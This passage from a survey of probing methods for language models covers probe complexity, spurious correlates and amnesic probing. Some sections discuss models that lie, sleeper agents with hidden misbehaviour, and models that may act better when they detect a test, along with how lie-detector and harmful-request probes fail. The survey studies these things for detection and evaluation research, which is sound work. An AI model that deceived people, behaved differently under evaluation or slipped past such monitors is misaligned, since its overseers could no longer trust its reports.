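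(They relate the norm to description length by treating the penalty as a prior over W, and say that this prior is a normal distribution. But a normal prior would penalise the sum of the squared singular values, which is 10 in the example, and theirs penalises the square of the sum, which is 16.)

The memorisation measure resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, but it shuffles labels among individual tokens rather than word types, and it records accuracy on the training data. After shuffling, different occurrences of "the" have different labels. FastText gives every occurrence the same vector, so no probe can memorise all the labels. BERT's vectors vary with context, so a flexible probe can tell the occurrences apart. The same MLP may therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText, which lowers BERT's hypervolume.

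### Results for parts of speech

For each task, language and set of vectors, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 linear probes with a penalty on the norm, 50 with a limit on rank, and 50 networks with up to five hidden layers for the memorisation measure. The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling.

| Measure | Vectors | Basque | Finnish | Turkish | English | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
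| Nuclear norm | BERT | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| | fastText | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| | One-hot | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Rank | BERT | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | fastText | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | One-hot | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Memorisation | BERT | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| | fastText | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
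| | One-hot | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The most surprising finding is that fastText and one-hot codes dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish under the nuclear norm. This must mean the two together, because one-hot codes have a smaller area than BERT in every language and so can't beat it at every level of complexity. One-hot codes lead among the simplest probes, and fastText leads among the rest.

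The finding also depends on the measure. When the measure is rank, which ignores the scale of the vectors, BERT has a larger area than fastText in every language except Turkish, and one-hot codes have the smallest area in every language.

### Were the tasks too easy?

Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's poor results to the tasks. A dictionary that gave each word its most common tag was right 86% of the time in English and Basque, 87% in Finnish, 83% in Turkish and 72% in Marathi. A similar dictionary for dependency labels, which first looks up the pair of words, was right between 58% and 68% of the time. Under the memorisation measure, simple probes were also about as accurate as complex ones, so there was hardly any trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

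They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. Their parser passes every vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. A learned matrix then scores each pair:

score(i, j) = head(hᵢ)ᵀ W dependent(hⱼ).

For each word j, the parser converts the scores into a probability for every possible head i. Parsers of this kind normally include a recurrent layer that mixes in context, but Pimentel and colleagues removed it, so any context has to come from the vectors. These are the hypervolumes under the memorisation measure:

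| Vectors | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| A fixed random vector for each word | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| One-hot, trained with the probe | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

BERT's lead over fastText in English is 0.17 for parsing, compared with 0.11 for dependency labels and 0.04 for parts of speech under the same measure. Parsing also gives BERT its largest lead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, BERT is slightly behind fastText. The Marathi treebank is small, and a flexible probe can memorise a few shuffled labels more easily than many, so nearly all the probes on BERT may count as complex under this measure.

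Parsing separates BERT from fastText by a wider gap than tagging does, but syntax may not be the reason. FastText gives both occurrences of "the" in a sentence the same vector, so this parser has to attach both to the same word. Any vectors that reflect word order would have an advantage. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, even an untrained recurrent layer more than doubled the share of recovered links. Pimentel and colleagues included random word vectors but no untrained network that reads the whole sentence, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from BERT's training.

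The argument that tagging is too easy is also weaker than it looks, because a researcher could score the probes only on the 14% of words that a dictionary tags incorrectly. *Structured but Silent* (2026) takes a similar approach to predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher, depending on the property, than a classifier that sees only which words occur. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) keeps its ordinary test but requires a probe for moral content to beat a word-based classifier by at least 10 points.

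A harder task often requires a bigger probe, though harder examples of a simple task don't. Linear probes did worse than MLPs at parsing, for example. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) describes this as a three-way trade-off. Simple tasks reveal little about contextual vectors, complex tasks need complex probes, and complex probes make it unclear where the score comes from. In English, for instance, the parser scores 0.39 even with random vectors that only identify each word. Plotting accuracy against probe complexity shows the effect of probe size, but it doesn't separate the parser's contribution from BERT's.

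### Probing by removing weights

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried to avoid adding a large probe by searching for a part of BERT that already does the task. They attached a mask to each weight or group of weights and trained the masks with a penalty that pushed them towards zero. A mask of 0 deletes a weight, and a mask of 1 leaves it at its pretrained value. At the same time, they trained an output layer that converts the vectors into labels.

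The table compares this method with an MLP probe that has one hidden layer. The scores are accuracy for parts of speech, correctly labelled links for parsing, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) for named entities.

| Task | Probe | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Pruning | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
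| Parsing | Pruning | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Pruning | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

Cao and colleagues say that pruning is better at finding properties and worse at learning them by itself, because it scores higher on the pretrained model and lower on random ones. Pruning does score higher on the pretrained model in all three tasks. But it scores lower in only three of the six comparisons with random models, and in neither of the two for parts of speech.

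Complexity is measured in bits, with one bit for each mask and between 1 and 32 for each MLP parameter. Pruning was more accurate than the MLP at every complexity. On parts of speech and parsing, pruning did well even with 72 bits, one for each large weight matrix in BERT, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

But the 72 bits leave out the output layer, which has 768 weights for every part-of-speech tag. If all 72 masks are 1, nothing is pruned and the model is BERT with a linear probe on top. The smallest MLP reduces the whole vector to a single number before its output layer, so it is weaker than that linear probe despite using more bits. The advantage at small sizes may therefore be weak evidence for pruning. Pruning still performs better at full size, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can use the entire model, whereas their MLP uses only the final layer.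 An MLP on a middle layer would have been a stronger baseline.

Pruning shows which weights a task does not require. The surviving weights for parts of speech were mostly in lower layers, those for dependencies were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. In the model with random layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) later adapted the method to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It dropped the trained probe and replaced deleted activations with activations from altered inputs instead of zeros.

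### Tasks that need no training

Levy and colleagues prefer to avoid the trade-off by not training a classifier. Their "indicator tasks" query the vectors directly, usually through the similarities between them, so there is no training set for a probe to memorise.

In their first experiment, they used RLACE to remove gender bias from BERT's vectors for words such as "captain" and "lipstick". A linear probe's accuracy at telling "masculine" from "feminine" words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, about chance. But the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. The score on a standard test of whether words lean towards "career" or "family" terms also fell very little, from 1.17 to 1.13.

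RLACE is designed to make linear classifiers fail, so a linear probe was bound to find little. An MLP probe might have detected what remained, but Levy and colleagues rejected nonlinear probes as too opaque. The neighbours may also share something other than gender. "Lipstick" and "skirts", for example, could stay close because both concern appearance.

Their second experiment removed grammatical information, such as tense and number, by repeatedly training linear classifiers and deleting the directions those classifiers used. One version deleted the directions for each property before starting on the next, and the other deleted them all at the end. The indicator takes four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", and picks the one that fits least well by cosine similarity. "Strolling" is the odd one out in grammar and "bumped" in meaning. The table gives the English results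 as percentages.

| | Original vectors | Delete after each property | Delete at the end | Ideal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, F1 | 92.80 | 46.39 | 64.24 | 37.50 |
| Picks the grammatical outlier | 9.40 | 20.20 | 3.60 | 0.16 |
| Picks the outlier in meaning | 77.45 | 41.10 | 88.70 | 87.76 |

The first version does better on the probe, while the second does better on the indicator. Levy and colleagues accept the indicator's result, partly because the first version seems to make grammar more prominent. However, random guessing would pick the grammatical outlier 25% of the time. The rise from 9.40% to 20.20% could therefore mean that the method damaged the vectors so much that the choice became closer to a guess, which would also explain why the score for meaning collapsed.

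The 3.60% figure also does not show that the second version removed grammar. Because the two outliers compete, grammar can still be present even if meaning outweighs it almost every time, and the probe's F1 of 64.24 suggests that it is. The probe measures whether a linear classifier can recover grammar, while the indicator measures whether grammar outweighs meaning in the similarities between words. The indicator does show that the first version destroys much of the words' meaning, which the probe does not detect.

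Levy and colleagues want researchers to report indicators alongside probes. They concede that there is no standard way to design an indicator and that its absolute score is as hard to interpret as a probe's. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in arithmetic addition, similarly supplements a linear probe with the "logit lens", which applies the model's own output layer to earlier vectors. A linear probe could reach 50% on new examples by memorising combinations of digits, but the logit lens cannot do this because it is not trained.

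### Current practice

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes linear probes as still the default tool, and many recent studies of large language models report only one kind of probe. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a linear probe on each layer and keeps the best. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses only linear probes to address concerns about probe complexity. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also uses only linear probes, after preliminary tests in which nonlinear probes were more accurate but ranked models and layers the same way.

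A linear probe isn't always simple, though. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) fits a linear probe to 48 prompts, each represented by a vector of up to about 4,096 entries, and warns that such a probe has far more capacity than it needs to separate them. The probe could probably fit shuffled labels too, which would put it at the complex end of the memorisation scale.

Other studies report accuracy at two levels of probe complexity. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), an MLP beats a linear probe by about 7 percentage points on a three-way classification of how models use their written reasoning, but the two do equally well at detecting when a model bypasses that reasoning. This suggests that only some of these distinctions are linear.

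Some papers report partial curves of accuracy against complexity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives accuracy for probes with 1, 20 and 100 autoencoder features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) varies the dimensions of a structured probe for the Othello model and reaches about 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for a linear probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trains a polynomial classifier that can stop at any degree. The first-degree part is a linear probe, and the second degree adds products of pairs of coordinates, which are enough to detect whether two coin tosses agree.

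Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closest to the original proposal in *What are They Thinking?*. They trained linear probes to detect concepts such as ambition, after compressing each vector to its directions of greatest variation. Each probe, whatever its size, reads a single direction. For ambition in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 parameters, 78% with 40, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. They emphasise that fewer than 80 parameters give good accuracy, but the full probe makes less than half as many errors as the one with 80. The small probes may do worse only because ambition doesn't lie along the directions of greatest variation.

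Hypervolume seems to be used more outside probing than within it. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses it to compare networks by error and size. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) uses it to compare how accurately and how early systems warn of failing conversations.

Sutter and colleagues provide the clearest recent case for plotting complexity. They varied the flexibility of the maps between a network and an algorithm. For a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began, so its score was no evidence of what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and a linear map came close only at the end. The best achievable score hardly changed, but the complexity needed to reach it fell as the model learned the task.

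## When a probe reads a correlate of the property

A probe learns whatever separates the classes in its training data. If every true answer in the training set also follows the user's instructions, and every false answer breaks them, the labels don't determine which of the two properties the probe detects. A simple form doesn't prevent this, and neither does high selectivity, as the plural probe that only detects a final "s" showed.

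In a toy example, let each answer have the vector (t, 3c), where t is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and c is +1 for answers that follow instructions and −1 for answers that don't. In the training set, t and c always agree. Many recent probes use a difference of means. The researcher subtracts the average vector of one class from that of the other and scores new vectors by their dot product with the result. Here the averages are (1, 3) for true answers and (−1, −3) for false ones, so the score is proportional to t + 9c. The probe gets every answer right when t and c agree. When they disagree, it gets every answer wrong, because the score depends on t but depends more on c, which causes more of the variation in the vectors.

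Researchers have found such correlates in their test data, in the wording of their prompts, and among properties that happen to coincide in the training set.

### Test items that the training data already answer

In edge probing, a common type of test for models like BERT, a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their vectors alone. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 of these datasets and found that a probe could answer many of the test items by remembering labels from the training data. They put the share at 97% for part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text. (They say they count only words with a single label in the training data, but 97% is too high for that, because many common English words have several tags. The figure probably includes any word that occurs with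 the same tag somewhere in the training data.)

They removed these items from the test sets and compared probes on BERT with probes on a copy of BERT with random weights. The table shows accuracy for MLP probes. The paper reports the accuracy on the remaining items and the percentage drop, which together give the accuracy on all items.

| Task | Items removed | Trained BERT, all items | Random BERT, all items | Trained BERT, remaining items | Random BERT, remaining items |
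|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 93.1 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

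On parts of speech, the trained model's lead over the random model grew from 14 points to 35. The random model lost more than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets, which suggests that its probes relied more on memorised labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary probes can distinguish trained from random networks once researchers remove the biased items, and that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets.

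However, the filter keeps only items that memorisation can't solve, so any probe that relies on memorisation is bound to do badly on them. The trained model also had a clear lead before filtering. On parts of speech, probes on the random model made about six times as many errors as probes on the trained model with the full test set, and about three times as many with the filtered one. Filtering widened the lead in percentage points even though it lowered this ratio. The filtered figures for this task also come from only about 1,600 of the original 56,684 test items.

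### Syntax in nonsense sentences

Removing repeated items doesn't stop a probe from using word meanings. Most people could guess the subject and object of a scrambled sentence about a dog, a bone and burying. A syntax probe could make the same guess from vectors that represent meaning but contain no syntax tree.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took 1,361 invented words that look like English, gave them regular endings such as "-s" and "-ed", and substituted them for real words with the same detailed part-of-speech tag, which left each sentence's dependency tree unchanged. They trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on the original and altered sentences, reasoning that a probe that reads only syntax should do equally well on both.

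One probe was the parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. The share of links it recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than with static embeddings combined with word positions.

The other was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which they scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. Their baseline ignored the words and gave all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

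These results show that something other than syntax contributes to the usual scores, but they don't show how much syntax the models represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the probes may be at fault rather than the models. They say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. The language models had not learned the invented words either and had to build vectors for them from unfamiliar combinations of word pieces, so they may have processed the sentences less well.

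Even a perfect score on nonsense would be weaker evidence than it seems. If we ignore direction and labels, a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees. Some are much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by favouring them. Including directions and this corpus's 36 dependency labels would raise the number of possible trees to just over a billion.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

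Some researchers want to know whether a language model can tell when it is being tested, because test results would be misleading if the model behaved better during tests. A typical probe for this "evaluation awareness" is the average vector for prompts that announce a test minus the average vector for prompts that look like ordinary use. The researcher chooses the wording of both kinds of prompt.

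Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use. He combined them into 36 pairs, each wrapped around the same task text, and scored the resulting probes on 400 separate prompts. The score, also used in earlier studies, was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer, so a probe that ranks every prompt backwards gets the highest possible score.

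Two earlier studies of whether this score rises with model size found opposite trends. Noël could produce either trend in four Qwen2.5 models by changing the wording. With the same announcement of a test and three different descriptions of ordinary use, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

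Correlations based on four models are noisy, and Noël calculates that chance alone would produce a mixture of signs like this 83% of the time. But the trend for a given wording was fairly stable. When he recalculated it on separate halves of the test prompts, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.874, after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The directions give clearer evidence. Two directions from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

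To see how many wordings a study needs, Noël divided the variance of the scores by its source. Let σ²_m be the variance between models, σ²_mw the variance that arises because models respond differently to different wordings, σ²_mi the same for test items, and σ²_r the remainder. With k wordings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn)).

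A reliability of 1 means that new wordings and items would leave the comparison unchanged. For the usual design with one wording, he estimates 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise this only to 0.021, because adding items doesn't reduce σ²_mw, which is 13.4 times as large as σ²_mi. An unlimited number of wordings would raise the reliability to 0.541. About nine wordings would be enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.8, but only if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from four models, and two other model families gave reliabilities between 0.012 and 0.263.

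Most of the prompts labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions, while the other prompts are real requests from users, and a classifier that only counts words separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also made directions with no meaningful content by randomly swapping the two members of each training pair. These directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores for the same models. A published score may therefore reflect little more than the format of the prompts and the freedom to choose the best layer. However, in one of the two earlier studies, the correlation between score and model size dropped only from 0.600 to 0.561 when he corrected for the choice of layer.

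### Truth and negation

Truth is a good test case because it correlates with many other properties. True statements are more common in text than false ones, they more often combine related things, and companies train chat models to produce them.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs from its vectors, one by Azaria and Mitchell and one by Burns and colleagues. Their online summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, reports that both methods, tested on LLaMA 30B, failed to generalise "in very basic ways". For example, classifiers trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" failed on statements containing "not".

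A probe could fail this way by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. This would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, because negation reverses the truth value. "Paris is not in France" is false even though the city and country match. Levinstein and Herrmann's results show that success on affirmative statements alone is not evidence of a general representation of truth, though they don't show that the classifiers used this particular shortcut.

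Training on both kinds of statement stops this shortcut from working. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more realistic lies with 95% accuracy. But other properties besides negation also needed to be separated from truth.

### Truth and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them from the usual assistant and half from the same models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character.

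The probes tested were all published linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. Their scores are AUROCs, which here measure how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false answer higher scores 0.

The first test keeps each answer with the prompt that produced it. All the true answers then follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. The second test places both answers after the character prompt. Three further tests set truth against another property:

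- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- Character's belief: the prompt says that, for instance, Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express this belief.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

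The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
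| A similar contrast, using the direction of greatest variation | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
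| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, six of the nine earlier probes have an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. On the compliance test, all but one score below chance, most of them far below. An AUROC of 0.032 means a probe separates the answers almost perfectly but in the wrong order, as the toy probe t + 9c did. Such a probe may still partly read truth, but obedience, or something closely tied to it, determines its score on this test.

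The exception is the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", which scores 0.956. This isn't much of a success, because the same probe scores 0.196 with the original prompts and 0.000 on the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues call it inverted throughout, although it scores above chance on the other two tests.

Obedience can't explain every result in the table. A true answer after a flat-earther prompt also breaks the instructions, so a pure obedience detector should fail when both the true and false answers come after that prompt. Yet the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scores 0.901 in that case and 0.032 on the compliance test. The model may represent breaking a formatting rule differently from stepping out of character.

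The probe based on "Are you a helpful AI?" comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment on sleeper agents, where simple probes detected hidden misbehaviour very well. Its score of 0.549 with the original prompts shows that success in detecting one kind of dishonesty may tell us little about how well a probe will detect another.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, introduced the probe that uses a follow-up question and found a similar gap between kinds of lying. Across 31 models, when prompts asked the models to lie or gave them a reason to, all four detectors generally did better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. One possible reason is that a prompted lie leaves traces of the prompt in the activations, which a detector can use without reading the model's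 beliefs. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney warns that this result is partly an artefact, because he had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

### Language proficiency across corpora

A correlate can also come from the way researchers combine datasets. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. The collections differ greatly in level. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays are at two lower-middle levels, while in one English collection every essay except one is at an intermediate level or above. A probe could therefore predict an essay's level fairly well by recognising only its language or exam topic.

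The researchers measured agreement with the human grades by weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When the training and test essays came from the same nine collections, the average kappa was 0.587. When they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, it fell to 0.379 in the paper's text, or about 0.36 in its table.

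A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. Some of the probes' drop is therefore probably due to differences between the collections that would make any method do worse, such as a narrower range of levels or a different grading standard. But the probes' lead over the baseline also shrank, from 0.141 to at most 0.043, so most of what they had seemed to add to the three length measurements did not carry over to new collections.

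### Requests that only sound harmful

A probe that detects harmful requests could filter a chatbot's inputs with little extra compute. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on ordinary instructions from one collection and harmful requests from another. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 99.5% on new requests from the same two collections, but 29.0% and 41.7% on two other collections of harmful requests.

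These two collections contain no harmless requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests that the probe flags. That share could be low because the scores shifted below the threshold, even if harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. AUROC would have distinguished such a shift from a failure to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence of a shortcut. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the style of the requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes were responding strongly to the phrasing of harmful requests. The language models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless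 ones. When asked directly, they classified at least 96.5% of the original requests correctly. But the probes could separate the two collections in the training data by style, so training did not require them to use that information.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that matches alarming but safe questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?". A probe needs more than alarming words to tell these apart. On kinds of prompt left out of training, the probes had an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931 in four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

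The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a different collection, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the prompts that merely sounded harmful. These percentages depend on OR-Bench's labels, which come from automated moderation and may sometimes be wrong. Changing the threshold wouldn't easily fix this, because at a threshold where the probes caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones in OR-Bench.

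### Remedies

A text-only baseline is the easiest check to run. If a classifier that counts words does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the probe reads anything deeper. The probe may still be reading the meaning, but words alone are enough to do as well on that test. A probe that beats the baseline could still be using a shortcut that the baseline misses, and the size of its lead depends on how good the baseline is. On XSTest, a classifier based on single words scored 0.679 and one based on short sequences of letters scored 0.728. A word count would also be a weak baseline for the compliance test, where the shortcut lies in the relation between the instruction and the answer.

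Contrast sets such as XSTest go further by putting the same alarming words in both classes. But they remove only the correlations their designers thought of. Even after training on a contrast set, Tsatsos's probes flagged about a third of the OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

Testing on a held-out collection can expose correlations that nobody anticipated. But a low score doesn't identify the cause, as the nonsense words showed, and a high score may only mean that the new collection has the same shortcut. Several of the truth probes had trained on data where the system prompt revealed the label, and they did well on the characters' answers with the original prompts, which also revealed it. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* notes that researchers commonly validate lie detectors on datasets closely related to the training data, which makes this problem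 more likely.

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the probe's training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple true and false statements, and on questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer violated the instruction. These questions made up a third of the training data.

In the toy example, suppose t and c agree in a fraction p of the training examples. The difference of means is then proportional to (1, 3(2p − 1)), and the score is t + 9(2p − 1)c. Truth outweighs obedience only if p is below 5/9, or about 56%, so a difference of means would still fail if t and c disagreed in one example in three. Logistic regression, which von Klinski and colleagues used, can put all the weight on t once the data include both examples where t and c agree and examples where they disagree, because only t then separates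 the two classes.

Their probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data with those correlations in mind. Its 0.976 on the character prompts is more impressive, although those prompts also set truth against likelihood and obedience. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so there must be at least one more correlate that the researchers had not identified. They say their own probe may also fail on other correlates.

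### Do simpler probes generalise better?

These studies give no sign that they do. For the essay-grading probes, we can average the published results over all layers and the seven language models:

| Probe | Same collections | New collection | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.561 | 0.338 | 40% |
| Logistic regression | 0.599 | 0.365 | 39% |
| MLP that predicts a number | 0.563 | 0.345 | 39% |
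| MLP that predicts a class | 0.617 | 0.377 | 39% |

The linear probes and the MLPs lost the same share of their scores. On new collections, linear regression did best with the three smallest language models and the MLP classifier did best with the four largest, so neither type of probe was better overall.

Wang and colleagues also compared linear probes with an MLP, using Gemma 3 4B. Each classified only 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites correctly. When GPT-4o changed the style as well, the MLP reached 90.2% and their main linear probe reached 82.7%.

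A linear probe can also miss the property altogether. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's probes took the average of two words' vectors and predicted whether the words were linked. A linear probe on that average can only add a separate score for each word, so it captures little about how the words relate. On the filtered Penn Treebank data, the linear probe scored 64.5% with trained BERT and 63.1% with random BERT, while the MLP probe scored 86.7% and 80.1%.

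The choice of training data mattered much more. The truth probes in von Klinski and colleagues' experiment were all linear, but their scores on the compliance test ranged from 0.032 to 1.000. Training on very few examples didn't help either, since the two probes built from a single question and its two possible answers were also the two weakest with the original prompts.

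## Information that can be read and information the model uses

The coin-toss example showed that a probe can detect exactly the property it was trained on and still reveal nothing about how the model produces its output. Language models can carry a lot of information they don't use, because each layer only adds to a vector. Information that came in with the word therefore stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

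### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, controlled what a model's training task required. The task was natural language inference, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested three properties: verb tense and the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. For each property, they trained one model on data where it couldn't help with the task and another on an equally large sample where it could.

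Probes scored similarly on the two models, but they should have done clearly better on the second if a good score showed that a model needed the property. The scores were also similar when the researchers trained the word embeddings from scratch, so the property can't simply have come from embeddings trained on an earlier task.

They also built artificial data where the main task was equivalent to XOR and the probe had to detect whether a text contained the letter "c". In some versions the letter partly or fully predicted the answer to the main task, and in another it was random noise. Probes detected the letter well above chance even when it was noise. These results show that a probe can score well on a property the main task doesn't require. They don't show whether the models used the properties when these were helpful, because testing that requires changing the vectors.

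### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the vectors and measuring how much worse the model then performs. They remove it by a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors at one layer, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
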